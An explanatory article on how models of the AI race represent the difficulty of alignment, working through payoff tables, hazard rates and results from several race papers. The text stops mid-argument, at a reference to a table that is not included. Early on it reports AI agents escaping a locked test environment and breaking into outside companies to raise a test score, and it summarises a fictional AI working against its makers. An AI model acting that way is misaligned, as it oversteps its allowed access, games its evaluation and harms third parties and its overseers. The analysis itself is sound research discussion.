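# How models of the AI race represent the difficulty of alignment research

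## What are these models, and where does alignment enter them?

Models of the AI race are simplified accounts, some mathematical and some narrative, of how rival companies or countries behave as they compete to build very powerful AI. Each developer gains from being first, but all of them stand to lose if any one of them builds an AI that escapes human control. That danger depends partly on how hard it is to make such an AI safe, so every model includes some assumption about that difficulty, even if it is only a single number.

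### Alignment and the reasons to race

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A modern AI model's behaviour emerges from automated training on large amounts of data, which can produce goals or habits that nobody wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. OpenAI disclosed a small example in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its AI agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Most race models concern something far worse, which Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and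 people have no clear way to regain it.

Alignment research develops methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI systems. Most modellers call it safety research. Its difficulty is the time, effort or lost performance it takes to bring the risk from misaligned AI down to a given level, and nobody knows how large that is. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He was judging the current state of the work, not how much remains.

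Developers may hurry under these conditions to gain the benefits of being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it could plausibly gain new markets, geopolitical leverage, military advantage and influence over standards. Developers may also hurry out of fear, because even one who would rather be careful expects a less careful rival to overtake. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in a July 2026 petition for international tools to pace frontier AI, which means deliberately developing it more slowly than is possible. They wrote that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. When such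 pressure leads competitors to cut their precautions repeatedly, the result is called a race to the bottom.

A strategic model reduces the AI race to a few players, their choices and the resulting payoffs. It is useful largely for separating risk that comes from the technology itself, and would remain if a single careful developer built it, from risk that comes from the rivals' incentives. The two look alike from outside, and Abraham and colleagues built their model partly to show policymakers which problems international coordination could address. Because a model's assumptions are explicit, a reader who disagrees with a number can also change it and work out the consequences. Such models are less useful for forecasting. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, warns that the paper's baseline numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any lab's capabilities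 or the actual risk of catastrophe.

### Four kinds of model

In game-theoretic race models, two or more developers each make choices based on what they expect the others to do. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and can see each other do so.

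In economic models with one planner, a single decision-maker weighs the benefits of new technology against its dangers, and rivals make no decisions. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), for example, technological development raises consumption but may threaten human survival. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator writes rules for one lab, and the foreign rival appears only as a deadline, a fixed limit on how late the lab may reach each level of capability. These models cannot explain why anyone races, but economists can use them to work out what pace would be best if somebody were able to set it, and then compare a race with that pace.

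Written scenarios narrate the AI race, often month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company through a series of increasingly strong AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* summarized how alignment goes in *AI 2027*: Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and Agent-4 works against its makers. The writers decided whether alignment succeeded for each system, rather than calculating it from an equation.

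In role-playing games, people act as the decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Day After AGI, a series of exercises run by RAND. Participants receive a scenario that combines an acute crisis for American national or economic security with a sign that transformative AI is approaching, and they work out a response under a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. Their choices draw on knowledge and habits that no payoff table contains. The designers, the facilitator or the rules of the game still determine whether the AI in the scenario is aligned.

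### A race between two developers

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. Abraham and colleagues use a game between two countries that is small enough to work through by hand. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The one that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger.

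The table below shows the expected payoffs for the illustrative values *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 1/4 and *c* = 1, with Developer 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Developer 2: baseline | Developer 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Developer 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The 6 is half of 10 plus half of 2. The 7 is three quarters of 10, plus a quarter of 2, minus the cost of 1. If Developer 2 keeps to the baseline, Developer 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Developer 2 accelerates, Developer 1 gets 5 by accelerating too and 3 by holding back. Developer 1 does better by accelerating in both cases, and the same holds for Developer 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accelerate. This equilibrium is stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone, but each gets 5 when both could have had 6 by holding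 back. This pattern is called a prisoner's dilemma.

If *c* rises from 1 to 3, two developers at baseline pace still get 6 each, but one who accelerates alone gets 5, so neither has a reason to break away. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains one too, because a developer facing an accelerating rival gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt when both players prefer mutual restraint. In its July report, Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that label because the type of game depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be.

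Much of a dispute about strategy can therefore be a dispute about alignment. In the table above, alignment affects the payoffs only through *c*, and Abraham and colleagues let *c* cover misuse of AI and instability between great powers as well as AI that nobody controls.

### Hazard, and two ways in which risk builds up

The payoff table does not include time. Models in which developers choose a pace must represent danger over time, and most of them use the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. (In ordinary safety writing, "hazard" instead means anything that could cause harm.) Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

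A hazard rate of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. It is below 12 percent because the danger in a later month matters only if the earlier months passed without catastrophe. The two figures are nearly the same for small risks but differ more for large ones. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. Comparing two models therefore requires knowing which quantity each one reports.

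Modellers also distinguish state risk from step risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk grows with the time spent at a given level of capability, because a misaligned system that stays in use longer has more chances to do harm. Step risk grows with each advance to a higher level of capability, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system.

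### Four representations of alignment

Safety work can enter a model as a cost, a probability, a milestone or threshold, or a stock of knowledge, and "alignment is harder" means something different in each case.

The cost form starts from the alignment tax, also called the safety tax: the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. According to the EA Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates efforts to get developers to pay this tax from efforts to make it smaller. Armstrong and colleagues model the tax as a subtraction from capability. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins the race. The upper limit on capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021)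 interprets µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers instead pay a cost every round and also move more slowly than unsafe ones. If alignment is harder, the same amount of safety slows developers more.

Other modellers assume a probability that the AI that wins the race will cause a catastrophe. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma does this, and *c* in the RAND table is similar, a fixed expected loss triggered by acceleration. Such models leave out safety research and represent harder alignment as a higher probability of catastrophe.

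A milestone is a point that safety research must reach before a developer can safely build a given system. It suits scenarios and games because a writer or facilitator can announce that somebody has reached it. A safety threshold is a moving milestone that marks the highest capability current safety methods can handle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at a constant rate that is slower than a firm's top development speed. The hazard rate is zero while the capability frontier (the level of the most capable AI in existence) is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and never falls as the gap widens. If alignment is harder, the milestone is further off or the threshold rises more slowly.

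Both of Gan's papers treat safety as a stock of knowledge that research adds to each month. A larger stock lowers the hazard of the present system and of every later one. Each addition of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard at a given capability and pace, so the hazard keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and there is no threshold at which a system becomes safe. The amount that a month of research adds is the safety yield, which is lower if alignment is harder.

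These forms overlap. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the safety level that a team picks is a cost because it slows the team, and it is also the probability that the team's AI works as hoped if the team wins. Safety research in Gan's models builds a stock, but it is also a cost because it uses computing power that the lab could have used for stronger models or for customers.

### What the players choose and what they take as given

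A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it and nothing the players do can affect it. Otherwise, the players choose it or it follows from their choices. In the two-developer table, the developers choose the pace, and the cost *c* is exogenous.

Models differ in which parts of safety are chosen and which are fixed. Fudenberg and Koh make the rise of the safety threshold exogenous. Their firms choose only how fast to develop, so a firm that wants to be safer can slow down but cannot hire more safety researchers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to devote to safety, so competition can reduce the safety work itself. Even two models that share a representation can differ here. Gan's racing labs choose how much computing power goes to capability research, but Gan fixes the share for safety, at 5 percent in the baseline, to isolate the incentive to go faster. In the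 paper on risk ceilings, a regulator's rule can change the safety share too.

This matters most when someone asks what would happen if alignment turned out to be easier. The modeller changes an exogenous number, such as the safety yield or the speed of the threshold, and works out how the players respond, but they can respond only through the choices the model gives them. If the model doesn't let a firm choose its safety spending, the firm cannot cut that spending when safety becomes easier, even though a real company might.

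It is also debatable whether the progress of safety research is exogenous in the real world. Assuming that it advances at a fixed rate is convenient and has some support. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety progress takes time, and that the amount of time still matters when AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. But if AI systems do that work, its speed presumably depends on their capability, which developers choose. Gan's equations allow for this by letting the safety yield vary with capability, although the main numerical scenario keeps it constant. A modeller who fixes the rate of safety progress assumes that slowing frontier AI development does not also slow safety research.

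## What happens when safety is a cost that slows a developer down?

In the simplest race models, a developer chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. Safety research does not accumulate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong and colleagues, released as a report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016) is the usual starting point. Its model is short enough to derive in full, and the derivation shows which of its conclusions depend on how it treats safety.

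### The equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and the other teams' safety levels don't affect that risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

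In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers are close to this position, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the AI will be to build. In this case, all *n* teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, so the cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *es*ε/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI would now be less likely to work. That is an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

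*s* = µ/(*en*),

or total safety if µ is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. Adding teams raises the risk because a team with many rivals probably won't win, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. The gain from reducing safety is the same however many rivals there are.

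### Why knowing more raises the risk

Teams that know their own capability, but not their rivals', can base their precautions on their chances of winning, so a weak team has to take more risks than a capable one. The equilibrium safety level for a team with capability *x* is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, that is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 percent instead of 50 percent.

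Some of that increase occurs because more capable teams use half of their advantage to be safer. This halves the range of scores, so a small cut in precautions is twice as likely to change the winner.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the most safety it can maintain without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, which falls as the gap narrows.

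The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from these formulas for several cases.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Capability range µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
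| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know their capabilities. The third row shows the reason most clearly. Without that knowledge, two teams with moderate enmity decide based on the average case, in which total safety is worth the lost speed. Once they learn their capabilities, a team with low capability cuts its precautions, and a team with high capability can't make up for this because safety can't go above 1.

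Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. When µ is large, knowing everyone's is more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability then takes risks only if that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that falls as 1/µ<sup>*n*</sup>. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough for a dangerous race, and the probability of that falls only as 1/µ.

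For the same reason, adding teams lowers the risk in one case instead of raising it. When µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share what they know about capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it secret, though they add that secrecy can get in the way of trust. This is weak support for secrecy in a real race, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh, who model firms that can change speed at any moment, reach the opposite conclusion. A firm that can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break away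 from a slow pace.

Enmity is easier to influence than information. One way to reduce it is a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model and shows that it affects the firms' behaviour only by lowering enmity, *e*. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms value a donation halfway between their own success and a disaster. Effective enmity then falls by a third. For two firms with public capabilities, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster drops from 67 to about 52 percent. Firms also gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. These results assume that the winner keeps its promise, but a company with transformative AI might have the power to break it.

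### Where the difficulty of alignment is hidden

This model has no symbol for how hard alignment is. Going from no safety to total safety takes exactly one unit of capability, whatever the technology. Another part of the model must represent this difficulty, and a small change to the model shows which part.

Suppose total safety reduces a team's capability by *k* units instead of one, so that its score is *c* − *ks*. Dividing every score by *k* gives *c*/*k* − *s* and doesn't change who wins, so this is the original model with µ/*k* in place of µ. If alignment takes away twice as much capability, the effect is the same as halving µ. With *e* = 1 and an original µ of 1, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent for two ignorant teams and from 80 to 90 percent for five.

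But µ also measures how much the teams differ in ability. If all the leading developers have similar talent and hardware, µ is small even when alignment work barely slows them down. The model therefore represents a race in which safety greatly slows developers in the same way as a race between evenly matched teams, because in both cases a small cut in precautions is likely to decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues describe µ as the importance of capability relative to risk-taking and regard it as largely a fact about the technology. They advise steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

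The model's treatment of safety builds in three further assumptions. First, each step towards safety slows a developer by the same amount, from the first tenth to the last. Second, complete safety is always achievable, so a single developer with no rivals would choose it and face no risk. Third, reducing how much safety slows developers never makes the race more dangerous, because a lower *k* works like a higher µ, which reduces the risk in all three information settings. Risk compensation, where people take more risk because a precaution has become easier or more effective, never outweighs the benefit in this model.

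### Firms that divide a budget

Capability is a matter of luck in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how to split scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which the economists call "doom", but delays AGI. The harder alignment is, the less a given amount of resources put into safety reduces that risk.

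In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous, because each firm moves part of its budget from safety to speed. This agrees with the result for ignorant teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom once somebody reaches AGI depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, reaching AGI is worth something to the firm that does it, so extra resources go partly into safety and the risk falls. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk.

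*Racing to the Precipice* has no such turning point. Doubling every team's capability doubles µ, and a higher µ always means less risk. The disagreement matters for policy because many proposals for slowing AI would restrict computing power. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Wioletta Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. A general cap on resources would do harm in a race with few firms if they responded by cutting safety.

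Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. As an illustration, suppose a rival will build AGI anyway, with a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and that winning without a catastrophe is worth 10. A firm that stays out expects to lose 50. A firm that joins, with an even chance of winning and the same chance of catastrophe, expects to lose 47.5, so joining is slightly better than staying out.

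Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 leaves that advantage of 2.5 unchanged, because the firm bears the loss whether or not it enters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes more generally that players race however large the shared catastrophe is. But the advantage stays at 2.5 only if the firm's entry does not make catastrophe more likely. If entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 53 percent, a firm facing a loss of 100 would do better to stay out, and at a loss of 1,000 a much smaller increase would be enough. The prospect of a severe catastrophe can therefore deter a developer that believes its own haste adds to the risk.

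Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider ways to change the firms' incentives. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private competitors. UChicago Harris reports that common rules relieve a firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, which could explain why AI companies call for regulation of their own industry. Mergers can also help in some settings by reducing the number of firms.

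In other models that trade safety against speed, competition can make developers more cautious. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same three economists, the danger requires at least two competitors, but additional ones make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy a risky AI and finds that competition can distort the timing in both directions. A first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. Firms may also wait too long because they would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run their own.

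### Races in which developers imitate success

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well rather than work out an equilibrium. In their paper *To regulate or not*, a race consists of *W* rounds of development, and in each round a player acts either SAFE or UNSAFE. Being SAFE costs *c* per round, and being UNSAFE raises a player's speed from 1 to *s*. (In *Racing to the Precipice*, *s* is the safety level.) Each round brings a modest income *b*, which the players share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*.

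Unsafe play carries two risks. In each round, an unsafe player is found out with probability *p*<sub>fo</sub> and earns nothing for that round. A player who has been unsafe throughout also suffers a setback with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> and loses everything. The probability of a setback is proportionally lower for a player who was unsafe only part of the time.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which starts with SAFE and then copies the opponent's last move. In a simulated population of 100 developers, one developer at a time compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e<sup>−β*d*</sup>), where *d* is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly developers respond to that difference. With β = 0.1, a developer switches 73 percent of the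 time if the other earns 10 more, and half the time if they earn the same. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Over many rounds of copying, the population spends most of its time with the strategies that spread most easily.

The results depend first on the length of the race. The authors call it early if the prize, averaged over the rounds, far exceeds the income from a single round. Take their values of *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5, and ignore the small income per round. Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 per round each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time and averages 150, if no setback occurs. Two unsafe developers average 75 each, again without a setback. With *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.6, an unsafe developer keeps its winnings 40 percent of the time, which gives these expected payoffs to the developer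 named on the left:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and developers copy the unsafe ones until everyone is unsafe and earns 30 instead of 50.

Developers earn more if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when *p*<sub>r</sub>, the probability of a setback, is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent when *s* = 1.5. Imitation favours safety only if *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent for the same *s*. At this higher threshold, the two strategies earn the same in a population split evenly between them. The safe half averages 25, and the unsafe half averages 112.5 × (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), which equals 25 when *p*<sub>r</sub> is about 78 percent.

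Regulation that enforces safety therefore helps when the probability of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, a range *To regulate or not* calls the dilemma zone. Above 78 percent, in the compliance zone, developers become safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, in the innovation zone, regulation makes developers worse off on average, because they would all gain from the extra speed. Conditional strategies do not help in the early race, because a conditionally safe developer responds to an unsafe rival only from the second round on, and by then the rival has a head start that wins the prize. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

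"Alignment is hard" could mean three things in this model. If it means that safe work costs more money, *c* is higher, but this doesn't affect the early race because *c* is in neither threshold. If it means that safe work is slower, *s* is higher and both thresholds rise. At *s* = 3 they are 67 and 89 percent, so unsafe development occurs over a wider range of risks. If it means that careless work is more likely to end in disaster, *p*<sub>r</sub> is higher, and a large enough increase leads developers to work safely. Someone who expects alignment to be hard could therefore use the same model to argue that developers will behave recklessly or well.

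In a late race, with *W* = 1,000,000, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more, and the advice reverses. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before setbacks. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as the probability of a setback is below 50 percent. But the conditionally safe strategy spreads whenever that probability is above 25 percent, because its followers lose little to an unsafe rival in a long race. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are more careful than is good for their earnings, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take risks. Less monitoring raises welfare in this range.

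That recommendation depends on how the model assigns the setback. The payoffs impose it on a developer who is always unsafe, but not on a conditionally safe one who became unsafe in response to a rival. If both suffered it, the 25 percent would rise to 50 and the gap would close. *To regulate or not* reports that the late dilemma zone shrinks and disappears in a version where the participants share the setback.

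A larger problem is that "social welfare" in the model means the developers' average earnings, which leaves out everyone outside the race. If each unsafe developer's setback in the early race also cost outsiders 100, on the scale where a safe developer earns 50, universal safety would be the better outcome at any setback probability above 14 percent, rather than above 33 percent. In the disasters that worry people who study misaligned AI, most of the victims are outsiders, so the innovation zone would almost vanish. The finding that safety rules can do harm is more relevant to ordinary product failures.

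### What unequal networks change

In the basic version, every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. A square grid, on which everyone has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, changed the results substantially. Unsafe play became rarer across nearly all early races, and the range in which regulation was needed shrank but did not disappear. In late races, risk-taking became more common on these networks, mostly where it benefited the group but occasionally where it did not.

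Much of this happens because the hubs, the best-connected developers, tend towards safety in an early race and their neighbours copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the largest hubs. Converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play in the early dilemma zone and did little harm where speed was the better choice. In the late race, making only the largest hub permanently safe, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the group would have earned more by taking risks.

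The result that might lead a regulator to supervise only a few central companies depends on hubs collecting a payoff from every link, which makes them look very successful to their neighbours. Dividing each developer's payoff by its number of links nearly eliminated the advantage of scale-free networks. The simulated populations also had between 100 and 1,024 members. That may suit the wider AI industry, but only a handful of companies compete at the capability frontier, and a network of five or six firms can hardly contain hubs that many others imitate.

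### People and language models in the same race

These models predict that players will become more careful as the penalty for carelessness rises. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this by having pairs of people play a short version of the race. Unsafe moves advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more in every round, but they added to the chance that the winner would lose everything. For a player who was always unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the prize was 100.

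Under these rules, two players who always play safe can each expect a payoff of about 59. Two who always play unsafe can each expect about 61 at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle risk and 7 at the highest. It would therefore be reasonable to expect a large difference in behaviour between the middle and highest risk groups. Fernández Domingos and Han registered this prediction in advance but found no such difference, and people often played unsafe even when the risk was 90 percent. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

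The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been, and when they were behind. Those who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the failed prediction. An evolutionary model with four strategies could reproduce the broad pattern across the three groups, but its best fit needed players who responded only weakly to success and often switched at random. With that much noise, exact thresholds such as 33 and 78 percent are a poor guide to what people will do. If fear of falling behind drives unsafe choices, a rule that discourages carelessness by increasing the careless party's losses may also achieve less than the equations suggest. A nine-round game is also very different from a company's decisions over several years.

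*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also tested seven language models in the race game, with two to five players, and found no common policy. Models that played unsafe equally often still responded differently to risk, to opponents and to their own position, and adding players did not shift behaviour consistently in one direction. Some models could recite the rules but failed to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and their moves changed when the same game was reworded. Researchers who want to use language models to stand in for developers in a simulated race would first have to show that the models understand the game.

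### If safety work also makes AI more useful

The main objection to all of these models is that safety may not slow a developer down. An AI that does what its developers intend is usually a better product. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots follow instructions, came largely out of alignment research and did much to make language models sellable. An agent that escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did, is dangerous and also causes problems for customers. When safety work adds more to a system's usefulness or speed than it takes away, the alignment tax is negative.

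In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tax of zero means *k* = 0. Precautions then don't affect who wins, so every team chooses total safety and the risk of disaster is zero, regardless of how many teams there are or how much they dislike each other. A negative tax has the same effect because precautions make a team faster. Ignorant teams choose total safety even under a positive tax, as long as *k* is no more than µ/(*en*). When µ = 1 and *e* = 1, that limit is one half for two teams and one fifth for five. Teams that know their own capability still take some risks at that limit. With five such teams and *k* at one fifth, the risk of disaster is 17 percent, down from 83.

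In the early race in *To regulate or not*, by contrast, whether safety slows a developer at all matters much more than by how much. All developers are equally able, so an unsafe one takes the whole prize even if it is only 1 percent faster. As *s* falls towards 1, the lower threshold falls to zero but the upper one falls only to 67 percent, so the dilemma zone widens. At exactly *s* = 1, safe and unsafe developers tie and share the prize, so any risk of a setback makes safety the better choice and the dilemma vanishes. A policymaker who relied on this model would see almost no point in reducing the slowdown without eliminating it, while one who relied on *Racing to the Precipice* would value every reduction. *Racing to the Precipice* is more believable on this point, because real developers differ in talent, computing power and luck, so a very small handicap rarely decides who wins.

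In the late race, a zero tax removes the case for encouraging risk-taking, because carelessness no longer brings any extra benefit. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms increase the risk by moving resources from safety to speed. With a zero tax, the spending that makes a firm faster would also make its AI safe, so adding firms would no longer increase the danger. Their result about racing at a negative expected value could still hold only if a substantial chance of doom remained for some other reason.

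The objection is much weaker if only part of the necessary safety work makes a developer more competitive. Following instructions and avoiding embarrassing failures help to sell a product, but delaying a release for months of testing, or studying dangers that will appear only in much stronger systems, mostly doesn't. Suppose the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is changed so that safety makes a team more competitive up to a level of 0.6, and each step beyond that slows the team as much as in the original. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, ignorant teams then stop at 0.6. The risk of disaster is 40 percent with either two or five teams, compared with 50 and 80 percent in the original model. Competition no longer pushes safety below 0.6, but it still keeps teams from going higher. The amount of safety that makes a developer more competitive probably also changes as AI becomes more capable. A safety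 tax function can represent this change because it gives the cost of safety at each level of capability, which a single parameter such as *k* cannot do.

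## Can easier alignment make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, easier alignment never makes the race more dangerous. In other models it can, because developers can respond to a safer technology by using it more aggressively. Progress in alignment research may then reduce the risk by less than expected, leave it unchanged or raise it. This risk compensation can occur without a rival, so the simplest case has only one developer.

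### A developer with no rivals

Suppose a developer picks a speed *v*, which can also stand for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys that AI. The developer gains *v* if no disaster occurs and nothing if one does. The probability of disaster is *kv*, where *k* is the difficulty of alignment, measured as the risk added by each unit of speed. The expected gain is *v*(1 − *kv*), which is highest at *v* = 1/(2*k*). At that speed the risk is 50 percent, whatever *k* is. If research halves *k*, the developer doubles its speed and its expected gain, but everyone else still faces a 50 percent risk of disaster.

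The 50 percent figure depends on the assumption that risk rises linearly with speed. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that analyses the single-developer case, uses an exponential curve instead, and its developer accepts a 63 percent risk. Safety research leaves the risk unchanged in both versions because it multiplies the speed available at every level of risk by the same factor, and the developer uses the whole gain to go faster.

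Most developers also risk losing the life they would have without the AI. If that life is worth *w*, the expected payoff becomes (*w* + *v*)(1 − *kv*), and the risk at the best speed is (1 − *kw*)/2, or zero if that is negative. This risk rises as *k* falls, because a developer who would have left a very dangerous technology alone starts to use it once it is somewhat safer. A limit on speed has the opposite effect, as the table shows.

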